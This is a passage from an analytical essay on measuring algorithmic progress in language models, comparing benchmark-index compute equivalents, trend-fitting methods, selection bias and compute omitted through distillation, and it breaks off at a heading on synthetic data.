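The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B does have an ECI score. It uses 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its compute budget is 39 per cent below that of Qwen2.5-72B. The implied gain is 10 at the mean slope, close to the 11 from the smaller model, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only the 10 includes the benefit of reasoning. The 10 also depends heavily on the slope, and rises to 38 at a slope of 3.2. Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning update of the 235B model scores 5.9 points higher, which raises the gain at the mean slope to 27 if the pretraining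 did not change.

### gpt-oss and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) had nearly equal training compute budgets, so their differences come almost entirely from the training recipe. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, and OpenAI says 3.6 billion of them are active for each token.

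OpenAI says only that the model was trained on trillions of tokens, which is too vague for the usual 6ND estimate. The budget can instead be estimated from chip time, about 210,000 hours on Nvidia's H100. The H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of that maximum. That gives about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to 14 trillion tokens under the 6ND rule. The total could be up to twice as high if OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic for most of the run, so "the same compute" here means the same within a factor of about two.

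In its newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which does much better on MMLU, to estimate the pace of progress. It uses the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to infer how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. Spread over the time between the two models, the saving in compute is 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

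The estimate is less precise than its annual rate suggests, because the models are about 5.2 years apart and the total gain lies anywhere between 37 and 4,200. It is probably also biased downwards. Each generation of the GPT models used to fit the relation had better methods as well as more compute, so the fit credits some of the benefit of better methods to compute. This makes the line too steep and the older recipe look better at scale than it was. Ho and colleagues describe the same bias in their own data, where the slope rises from 0.168 to 0.22 capability units when they fit it across all models instead of within families.

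This estimate is effectively a compute equivalent based on one benchmark instead of an index. Repeating it with the ECI requires substitute models, because the December edition has no score for GPT-3 or gpt-oss-20b, and the current fit excludes all models released before 2023, according to Epoch AI's benchmarks page. The most closely related models with scores are InstructGPT 175B, which is GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and gpt-oss-120b, which took about ten times as much chip time as gpt-oss-20b.

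These two models are 35 points apart, more than any other pair in the table, and the implied gain depends heavily on the slope. Over the same 5.2 years, the gain is 16-fold (1.7-fold a year) with the slope of Llama 2, 49-fold (2.1-fold a year) with the mean slope, and 6,000-fold (5.3-fold a year) with the slope of Llama 3.1.

That range is close to Epoch AI's 2-fold to 5-fold, but the agreement is a weak test because the MMLU estimate is compatible with most of the slopes that the Llama families already allow, from 3.2 to 7.0. A gain of 37 requires a slope of 6.0, and a gain of 4,200 requires a slope of 3.3, so the estimate can't identify the right slope. The InstructGPT score is also uncertain, with an interval from 79.98 to 111.67. At the mean slope, the ends of that interval imply gains of about 14 and about 3,700.

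The gains also reflect OpenAI's commercial choices. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on 14 trillion tokens, nearly 4,000 for every active parameter. That uses training compute inefficiently, but a small network is cheaper to run. Comparing two released models measures the training recipes developers chose, which are not always the most efficient ones they had.

### A pair with an independent estimate of the gain

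DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla come closer to a real test. Gopher, from December 2021, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, released the following March, used about the same compute but has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The data and architecture changed little, so the recipe gain should come mostly from the new balance between parameters and tokens, and a scaling law can estimate that gain without benchmark results.

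DeepMind fitted the usual scaling law, L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e, to its experiments, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and e = 1.69. Without the constant e, the predicted loss is 0.303 for Gopher and 0.247 for Chinchilla. A scaled-up Gopher with the same ratio of roughly one token per parameter would need about 570 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens to reach 0.247, which takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain in compute efficiency is about 3.6-fold.

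Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the law to DeepMind's data and got different constants, which give additional tokens a stronger effect. The same calculation with these constants gives a gain of about 2.0, so the independent estimate is between 2.0 and 3.6, depending on the fit.

The index gives 2.9 at the mean slope, an error factor between 0.8 and 1.4. At a slope of 6.9, the average for the LLaMA and Llama 2 families, it gives 2.3. That slope suits the pair better because those families cover the part of the scale where Gopher and Chinchilla fall. Both estimates are correct to within a factor of two.

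The implied gain could still be right by luck. The December edition puts Gopher between 82.31 and 109.54 and Chinchilla between 89.86 and 116.42, and a 5-point change in the gap would multiply or divide the implied gain by 2.4. The scaling law also predicts loss, not benchmark results. The result is encouraging mainly because the change of recipe is simple. DeepMind did not add reasoning or select data to suit particular benchmarks, so there is less reason for loss and benchmark results to diverge.

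### What the Olmo models could add

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so they could allow this kind of test for modern recipes. The first 7-billion-parameter Olmo, from February 2024, trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, and its successor of the same size, from that November, trained on about 4 trillion. By the 6ND rule, their budgets are about 1.0 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If ECI rises with compute at the rates seen for LLaMA and Llama 2, the additional compute should add only about 3 points, and any larger gain would be attributed to the recipe.

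The second generation's training ends with a short stage on more carefully selected text, and the institute also released the model from before that stage. Researchers could score both versions on the index to see how much of such a gain appears during that stage, whose compute they know.

Neither edition of the ECI used here lists an Olmo model, so the comparison can't yet be made. Adding Olmo models should be easy, since Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results per model, but the benchmarks would have to suit models of this strength. The first Olmo would score near zero on most of the difficult tests in the current fit, so its position would depend on a few older tests.

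### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Their scores are similar, and Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's training compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's. Neither company has published its budget, so this pair can't test a conversion. It is useful as a warning about annual rates.

If a fivefold saving in one month continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho and colleagues use this figure to show how their direct-comparison method can go wrong, and Epoch AI's newsletter repeats it among its "ludicrously fast" estimates. The calculation leaves out GPT-5's higher score. Counting its 3.7-point lead at the mean slope doubles the one-month gain to tenfold, which would compound to 10¹², or a trillion, over a year.

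An error in the compute ratio distorts the annual rate more when the interval between the two models is shorter. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the annual rate is off by about 14 per cent over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss, but by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, over one month.

A more basic problem, which better data would not fix, is that the two models come from different laboratories. The pair measures the gap in efficiency between those laboratories in the summer of 2025, and the release dates have almost no bearing on it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's methods in August were five times as efficient as its own methods in July. If xAI had released Grok 4 a month after GPT-5, with both models unchanged, the same arithmetic would have shown efficiency falling at the same implausible rate.

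A gap of this size between developers is not unusual. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three older model families, DeepMind's Gopher, EleutherAI's Pythia and Cerebras's Cerebras-GPT, each trained with its own fixed recipe and without distillation. According to the post, the compute needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, differs among them by a factor of ten or more. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that a tenfold gain in compute efficiency between two models needn't reflect progress over time.

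Comparing GPT-5 with an earlier OpenAI model removes the difference between laboratories. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scores 13.1 points lower in the September edition, a gap equivalent to 11 times the compute at the mean slope. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the efficiency gain would be more than 11-fold in about five months. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not, so this gain is a poor guide to the pace in an ordinary half-year. The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

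## Trends fitted across many models, and selection bias

One unusual pair of models matters less in a trend fitted to dozens of models. Researchers usually fit such trends to estimate an annual compute saving, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Most of the estimates below depend on converting index scores into compute, so an annual saving known from another source would test the conversion. But the estimates range from under 3-fold to nearly 60-fold a year, and no outside figure is precise enough to show which is right.

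### The methods side by side

Ho and colleagues base their main estimate on the mean slope of the three LLaMA families, k = 0.168. They use it to calculate a recipe quality, b = C − k ln F, for every model with known compute. Among the models that were the most capable at their release, b rises by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If they instead follow the most efficient models, those with the highest b at each date, the factor is 9.

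Their appendix has three alternatives. Fitting a single slope to all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, gives 2.7 or 3.5. Regressing scores on log compute and release date together, using ordinary least squares, gives 20. The score-band method needs no slope. Within a band of scores 0.3 units wide, it selects the first model and each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement falls. The median over ten bands is about 10.

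Aaron Scher's essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* applies nearly the same method to AAII scores for models from 2023 to 2025, with a threshold every 5 points instead of bands. The median saving is 16-fold a year. The mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

| Method | Index | Annual saving (times) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
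| Family slopes, most capable models | ECI | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Family slopes, most efficient models | ECI | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| One slope for all models, most capable models | ECI | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One slope for all models, most efficient models | ECI | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Least squares on compute and date | ECI | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Score bands, median | ECI | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Score thresholds, median | AAII | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |
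| Score thresholds, weighted mean | AAII | 57 | 9 to 30,000 |

The ranges for the single slope and least squares are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The ranges for the family slopes span the results from all three families, and those for the bands and thresholds run from the lowest single result to the highest.

Ho and colleagues reasonably trust their score bands less than their main estimate, because so few models fall into each band. Scher replies, also reasonably, that the main estimate takes its slope from only 12 models. Ho and colleagues also exclude distilled models, while Scher includes them, arguing that developers who are catching up will naturally learn from existing models. Including them changes the main ECI estimate only slightly, from 6 to about 5.

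### One calculation with different slopes

Apart from the score bands, the ECI estimates are close to being a single calculation. Suppose the best score rises by s units a year while training compute grows by a factor of G a year. Since C = k ln F + b, the yearly rise is s = k ln G + Δb, where Δb is the yearly gain in recipe quality. The annual saving is then

exp(Δb/k) = exp(s/k) / G

Ho and colleagues put s at 0.55 units a year for the most capable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of G = 4.1 for notable models. With both numbers fixed, only k can vary. The last column below applies the formula, which neither paper contains.

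| Source of the slope | k | Published annual saving | Saving from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Mean of three families | 0.168 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Least squares with date | about 0.12 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 24 |

The least-squares slope is about 0.12, which is the yearly gain in that fit, 0.37 units, divided by ln 20. The formula comes close to every published figure, so the differences between these rates come almost entirely from different values of k. Each rate was calculated from a slope, so it isn't evidence for that slope.

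An outside estimate of the annual saving could be converted into a slope, because the formula can be rearranged as k = s / ln(G × annual saving). The best-known candidate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and other colleagues that measured loss instead of using an index. Tadepalli gives its result, from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a saving of about 2.7-fold a year and implies a slope k of 0.23, higher than in any of the LLaMA families. The interval allows slopes from 0.17 to 0.28, and the family mean is right at the lower edge of that range.

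This would suggest that the usual k is too low and that compute equivalents are too large, but the loss figure covers only pretraining. Every model that has raised the best score in Ho and colleagues' data since October 2024 is a reasoning model, and gains from reasoning training count toward an index but not toward pretraining loss. The outside rate is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's newsletter, using updated data, gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which allows any k from 0.10 to 0.30.

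### What happens inside a score band

Score bands don't use k, so they can be used to check it. On a graph of score against log compute, a better recipe shifts the line left, because a given score takes less compute, and up, because a given amount of compute produces a higher score. The slope is the upward shift divided by the leftward shift. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 10-fold a year, a leftward shift of 2.3 in natural logarithms. They also found that the best scores among models trained with about the same compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. Dividing 0.4 by 2.3 gives 0.17, almost exactly the slope from the LLaMA families.

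This match is probably luck. Individual estimates of the upward shift range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. Even the middle half of each set of estimates, 0.3 to 0.8 units and 3-fold to 40-fold, is consistent with slopes from 0.08 to 0.73.

The scatter comes from having few models and short periods. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 units, which gives 400-fold savings, holds nine models, and the band from 1.3 to 1.6, which gives 300-fold savings, holds seven. The two bands share two thirds of their width and very likely the models responsible for the large savings. Each band also spans a range of capability. At a slope of 0.168, its width of 0.3 units is equivalent to a sixfold difference in compute. If the first model is near the top of the band and a later one is near the bottom, the compute requirement can appear to fall sixfold without any improvement in the training recipe. If the two models are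 six months apart, that is equivalent to a 36-fold fall per year.

Scher's thresholds have no upper edge, so a model counts toward every threshold below its score. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the version of the AAII he used and is the first model in his data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Its large training compute is therefore the first point on the line for all four thresholds, though a much smaller model could have reached 5 points. This makes the lines at the low thresholds too steep.

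The most extreme of Scher's main results, about 30,000-fold a year at 45 points, comes from a line that spans less than seven months and falls by a factor of about 300 over that time. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, and Scher agrees that nobody made a tenfold improvement in that week. When Scher also includes models with less certain compute estimates, which adds Grok 4, the result at 50 points is 2.65 × 10¹⁶-fold a year, based on three models released within nine weeks.

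Even a result that looks ordinary can be this fragile. At 10 points, a line fitted through three models gives a saving of 70-fold a year. Leaving out one model at a time, and letting others take its place where they qualify, gives estimates from 1.15-fold to 10 million-fold a year.

Errors in the compute estimates also bias the trend. The method uses the lowest compute at each threshold, so a figure that is much too low usually ends up on the line, while one that is too high affects the line only if the model was the first to reach the threshold. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models, including Aya Expanse 8B.

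### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B

A commenter on the essay argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were inflating the estimate, because any efficient developer that matched them would seem to have made very fast progress. The commenter expected the method to agree with earlier, lower estimates once Scher removed the two models.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought this was a large change for two models, and suspected that Grok 3 alone was responsible. Scher's figures support this. Without Grok 3, the rate at the 45-point threshold falls from 4.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. That threshold has 8 of the 68 units of weight, so the weighted mean should fall from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude, which accounts for the full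 drop from 57 to 44.

The objection was wrong about the cause but right that the mean is fragile. Even without Grok 3, the 45-point threshold gives about 3,300-fold a year, which is not credible. Dropping that threshold lowers the weighted mean to about 25, while the median stays at 16. The 60 in the title therefore depends heavily on one short trend line, and the median is the better summary of Scher's data.

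Other doubts apply to the median too. Developers may have trained later models with the index's benchmarks in mind, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also do more of their computation when answering. Artificial Analysis labels some older models' scores as estimates without a clear explanation, but this seems less serious because starting the analysis in July 2024 gives a median of 17.

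The two sides' views were fairly close by the end. The commenter agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catching up with existing models, and Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### A forecast that outlived its index

Two dated forecasts from the same discussion could have tested these rates on new models. Both start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and an AAII score of 65.9. They predict the least training compute needed to score 65 one year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³, roughly the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-20b, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The commenter's figures amount to a 13-fold reduction in a year, with a range from 4-fold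 to 63-fold.

The deadline has passed, but published scores can't show whether either forecast was right, because the index has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 3.0, which was current when the forecasts were made, ended in December 2025. Version 4.0 dropped three of version 3.0's ten benchmarks in January 2026. Later versions dropped or replaced four more, including the science test GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) removed in early September 2026 because models had saturated it. Version 5.0 removed the remaining three in October.

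No simple correction converts the old threshold to the new versions. The news site The Decoder reported that the top score fell by about a third, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 arrived. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score seems to have fallen by half, since Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026), a page that republishes Artificial Analysis data, listed the model at 32.9 in April.

A small model can take a lot of compute to train, so later high scores from small models don't necessarily support fast progress. Willison (2026) notes in an August blog post that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, its training stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, the top of the commenter's interval, only if it used fewer than about 6 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion.

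Researchers could still settle the original question by running the ten old benchmarks on the best candidates from 2026. They would also need the two old grading models, each of which marked answers on one of the benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced both. The ECI offers an easier but different test. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144 for the model, whose rank has fallen from 10th of 142 models at release to 100th of 242. Many models now score higher, but finding the one trained with the least compute would require reliable compute figures for all the serious candidates.

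### Hidden differences in recipe quality

More data would narrow the scatter but would not remove the selection bias that Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers know how good their own recipe is when they choose how much compute to use. If developers with better recipes tend to use more compute, or less, a regression can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the compute.

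Whitfill's target is the 2024 paper on loss, but the algebra works equally well for an index. Let t be the release date in years, and write a model's recipe quality as

b = b₀ + gt + u

where g is the average improvement per year and u is how far this recipe lies above or below the average for its date. Nobody observes u. A least-squares fit of scores on ln F and t leaves it out, and in a large sample the fitted slope k̂ and fitted yearly gain ĝ are

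k̂ = k + δ

ĝ = g − δ ln G

Here δ is the covariance between ln F and u, divided by the variance in ln F that the release date doesn't explain. G is again the annual growth factor of compute.

If the developers with the best recipes also use the most compute, δ is positive. The fit then attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute, so k̂ is too high, ĝ is too low, and the estimated annual saving exp(ĝ/k̂) is too small. If developers with good recipes use less compute, δ is negative and the estimated saving is too large, provided k̂ stays positive. Both cases are plausible. A company with a large dataset may also have the best engineers, but a company whose recipe is well ahead can release the leading model without a huge training run.

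The ECI figures allow a rough guess at the sign of δ. Slopes from single families avoid the bias because every model in a family uses the same recipe. Their mean is 0.168, while least squares gives about 0.12. That would make δ about −0.05 and the least-squares rate of 20-fold a year too high. DeepSeek-V3 fits that pattern, since it scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B and used a fraction of the compute. But the slope for Llama 3.1 is 0.12, and if that is the right slope for strong models, the least-squares fit is not biased.

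Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. He set true progress in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year and added random differences in recipe quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5 per cent a year when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The largest error across all the correlations he tried was about fourfold. The size of the error depends on how much recipes differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking these figures too seriously.

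He also makes a more speculative argument that the 2024 paper overstates progress ninefold. Controlled experiments put the exponent β, which describes how loss falls as the dataset grows, at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper found about 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting this would cut the estimated compute saving from 2.7-fold a year to about 12 per cent a year, with the compute requirement halving every six years instead of every eight months.

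Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and his formulas suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. Correcting β also changes the estimated yearly gain, which the ninefold figure holds fixed. With β at 0.37, dataset growth of more than about 12 per cent a year would by itself have reduced loss by more than the trend shows. Datasets grew much faster than that, from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla in 2022. The corrected rate of progress would then be negative, which is hard to believe. This calculation uses Whitfill's simplified model, which omits parameter count, but it suggests that much of the gap has another cause. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

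Compute and time are also hard to separate if a recipe saves more compute at larger scales, because rising budgets then make recipes appear to improve with time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to the Solow residual, economists' measure of output growth that input growth doesn't explain, and argues that the usual model is wrong because better methods have mostly favoured large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that this scale dependence may account for most of the measured progress, a claim that depends on ablations.

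Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, replied to Whitfill in Epoch AI's newsletter. He concedes that the 2024 paper treated all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time, which is "clearly false", and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still considers a several-fold annual saving likely, with a best guess of 10-fold and an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, partly because he doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all indicate rapid progress.

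The estimates may agree because the approaches share much of their data. All the ECI rates use the same scores, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, as Ho and colleagues did. GPQA Diamond counted towards both indices at the time. If efficient developers tend to use less compute, the least-squares estimate is too high, and so are the threshold estimates that start from an inefficient model. The 2024 paper is more independent, since it uses loss and mostly older models, but Whitfill found the problem in that same paper. As a remedy, he proposes that researchers randomly assign compute or recipes in experiments, or find something that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting their recipes.

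## Compute that reported training totals leave out

Reported training compute is usually incomplete, and better statistics can't correct that. Developers and databases usually count the operations spent on training the model itself, but leave out most of the compute other models used to support that training and all the compute the finished model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the organization's totals include pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and post-training (the tuning that follows), but exclude uses such as generating synthetic data.

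If the true training total is m times the reported total F, the efficiency gain E/F is m times too large, even if the index score and the slope are exact. The index then seems to overstate compute, although the error is in F. In the cases below, m ranges from almost exactly 1 to about 34, depending on what the reported total omits and on the analyst's question.

### Teacher models

In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Originally this meant copying the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Many people now also use the term for training on text that the teacher generated.

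DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of BERT's training compute, an apparent gain in compute efficiency of about 33-fold (1/0.03). But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. Including all of BERT's training compute raises DistilBERT's total to 1.03 times BERT's, which turns the gain into a slight loss (1/1.03, or about 0.97).

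The teacher also has to process the training text so that the student can copy its probabilities. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it. Since the student has 60 per cent of BERT's parameters, the teacher's processing adds about 56 per cent to the student's training compute. If the 3 per cent covers only the student, the gain is about 21-fold, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Even this overstates the gain, because a smaller BERT trained from scratch to 97 per cent of the original's capability would also have needed less compute than the original.

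An estimate can also count part of the teacher's training compute, rather than all or none of it. If n models or products share that compute equally, the gain is 1/(0.03 + 1/n), ignoring the compute the teacher uses for reading. The gain is 7.7 when ten share it and 25 when a hundred do.

How much of a teacher model's training compute to count toward a distilled model depends on the question. A developer that downloads an open teacher doesn't have to train it, so an estimate of the compute others need to catch up should leave the teacher's training out. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time should include all of it. A company that sells access to its large model and also distils several small ones from it should divide the large model's training compute among all these uses, though no division is uniquely correct.

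Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a similar split for regulators in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. A developer would count any teacher model it trained and any model outputs it bought, but not open resources it got free from others. They suggest an exception for open models the developer itself released recently, perhaps within the previous six months, because it could otherwise hide compute by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it. These rules are meant to stop developers from evading legal thresholds, but they also suit a study of how much compute one company had to use.

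Experiments support allocating a teacher model's training compute according to how the teacher is used. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had uses beyond training one student, and only up to a compute budget that grew with the student's size. They measured loss, not benchmark results, so the thresholds may differ for a capability index.

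In distillation experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Suppose two teachers reach the same loss, but one took ten times the compute because of a poor training recipe. Their students should be equally good, yet counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student gives one a much higher total than the other. This method therefore measures the compute that was used, which can be much more than the student needed. Some students in the experiments also got worse when the teacher became too strong for them to imitate.

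### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, is a modern teacher model with a usable compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, these examples total about 4 billion tokens.

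For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass over this text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and writing it took R1 about 3 × 10²⁰. Together they add 0.03 per cent to the student's pre-training compute. R1's own training is a much larger omission. The last two columns below show the factor by which including it raises each student's total, assuming that Alibaba pre-trained every size on 18 trillion tokens. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, and the budgets and multipliers are calculated here.

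| Student | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) | Pre-training (FLOP) | Multiplier, R1 in full | Multiplier, R1 split four ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 94.3 | 62.1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 14B | 93.9 | 59.1 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 49.1 | 7.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.5B | 83.9 | 33.8 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 26 | 7.2 |

In distillation, the compute attributed to the teacher adds little to the total for a large student but makes up most of it for a small one. This is a problem for methods that look for the least compute at a given score, because they tend to select small models.

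DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a 70B Llama model, which scores about 11 ECI points above Llama 3.1 70B. At the mean slope of 5.4 points, this lead is equivalent to 7.7 times the compute, though the extra training used less than a thousandth of the original compute. Counting all of R1's training compute multiplies the total by only 1.6, which leaves a gain of 4.7 times. At the Llama 3.1 slope of 3.2 points, the gain falls from 31 times to 19 times. Omitting R1's compute therefore explains a modest part of the lead. Some of the rest comes from longer answers, because the distilled model reasons before it replies, and some may come from Meta's later tuning, since DeepSeek started from the newer Llama 3.3.

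A several-fold saving from distillation is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which draws on broader but patchy evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Savings vary much more on single benchmarks. For models distilled from R1, they are several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH, so a composite index with many mathematics tests will give distilled models higher compute equivalents than a broader index will.

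DeepSeek-V3 also had a teacher model, and Casper and colleagues object that V3's reported cost of under $6 million omits the training of R1. The teacher can't have been the released R1, because DeepSeek built that model on V3. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it was an earlier version of R1 based on DeepSeek-V2.5. Adding the released R1's training compute to V3's total would count V3's own pre-training twice. The omitted compute is too small to explain V3's implied 26-fold gain in compute efficiency over Llama 3.1 405B, since the gain would still be 13-fold even if training the earlier teacher had taken as much compute as training V3 itself.

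A distilled model's own training total may leave out most of the compute behind it, as Alibaba's Qwen3 series shows. The large models went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, while the small ones, among them Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned from the large ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours and gave better results. If the four stages would have used 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, distillation cuts the small model's total by only about 8 per cent. Adding the full pre-training of the 235B model, a possible teacher, would multiply the total by about seven. This correction applies to the finished model's further lead over Qwen2.5-72B but not to the elevenfold saving, because that comparison used base models from before the distillation stage.

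### EXAONE 4.0 1.2B

LG released EXAONE 4.0 1.2B on 15 July 2025, a year after Llama 3.1 405B. If LG trained it on 10 trillion tokens, training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. EXAONE strongly affects Scher's trend line for the training compute needed to score at least 25 on the AAII, which starts with Llama 3.1 405B and falls 210-fold a year. Leaving out one model at a time gives rates from about 50-fold to 320-fold a year. Nobody in the discussion of Scher's essay could explain how such a small model scored so high.

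One possible explanation for the small model's high score is that it learned from a larger teacher model. LG released a 32-billion-parameter model in the same series, which would take 27 times the compute to train on the same number of tokens. If that model was the teacher, counting all of its training compute would multiply the small model's total by about 28. The high score alone doesn't establish that LG used a teacher.

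Reasoning may also help explain EXAONE 4.0's score. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting, and EXAONE 4.0 has a reasoning mode while Llama 3.1 405B does not. The smallest R1 student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combines distillation with reasoning training. It scores 83.9 per cent on MATH but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, where guessing gives 25. A small model with such uneven scores can reach a respectable average without matching a large model's general ability. The first check would be EXAONE's results on the separate AAII benchmarks. If it is strong in mathematics and weak on tests of knowledge, distillation or reasoning training becomes the more likely explanation. If its results are even, a possible error in the compute estimate becomes more worth investigating.

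### Why admitting distilled models changed little

When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their central estimate of the annual compute saving fell from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. Their test can't support the conclusion that distillation hardly matters, even though the change was small.

The labels identifying distilled models are unreliable. Ho and colleagues note that laboratories often don't disclose distillation and that even leading models may have been distilled from other models. They suggest that OpenAI's o3 could have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models also trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data, so the main sample probably still contained distilled models. With distilled models included, the interval for the yearly gain in recipe quality runs from 0.0 to 0.5 units. At the new mean slope of 0.1625, that corresponds to anything from no compute saving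 to a saving of about 22-fold, so a shift from 6-fold to 5-fold is well within that range.

The test also did not add any teacher's compute to a student's total. It only changed which models entered the fit. Adding the teachers' compute might not change the annual rate much either. If every true total were three times the reported one, every recipe quality b would fall by the same amount and the annual saving would stay the same, but each model's E/F would still be three times too high. Only growth in the missing share distorts the rate. If m, the ratio of true to reported compute, rose from 1 to 2 over two years, the annual saving would come out 1.4 times too large. A stable annual rate is therefore not evidence that any one model's compute figure is complete.

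### Synthetic data

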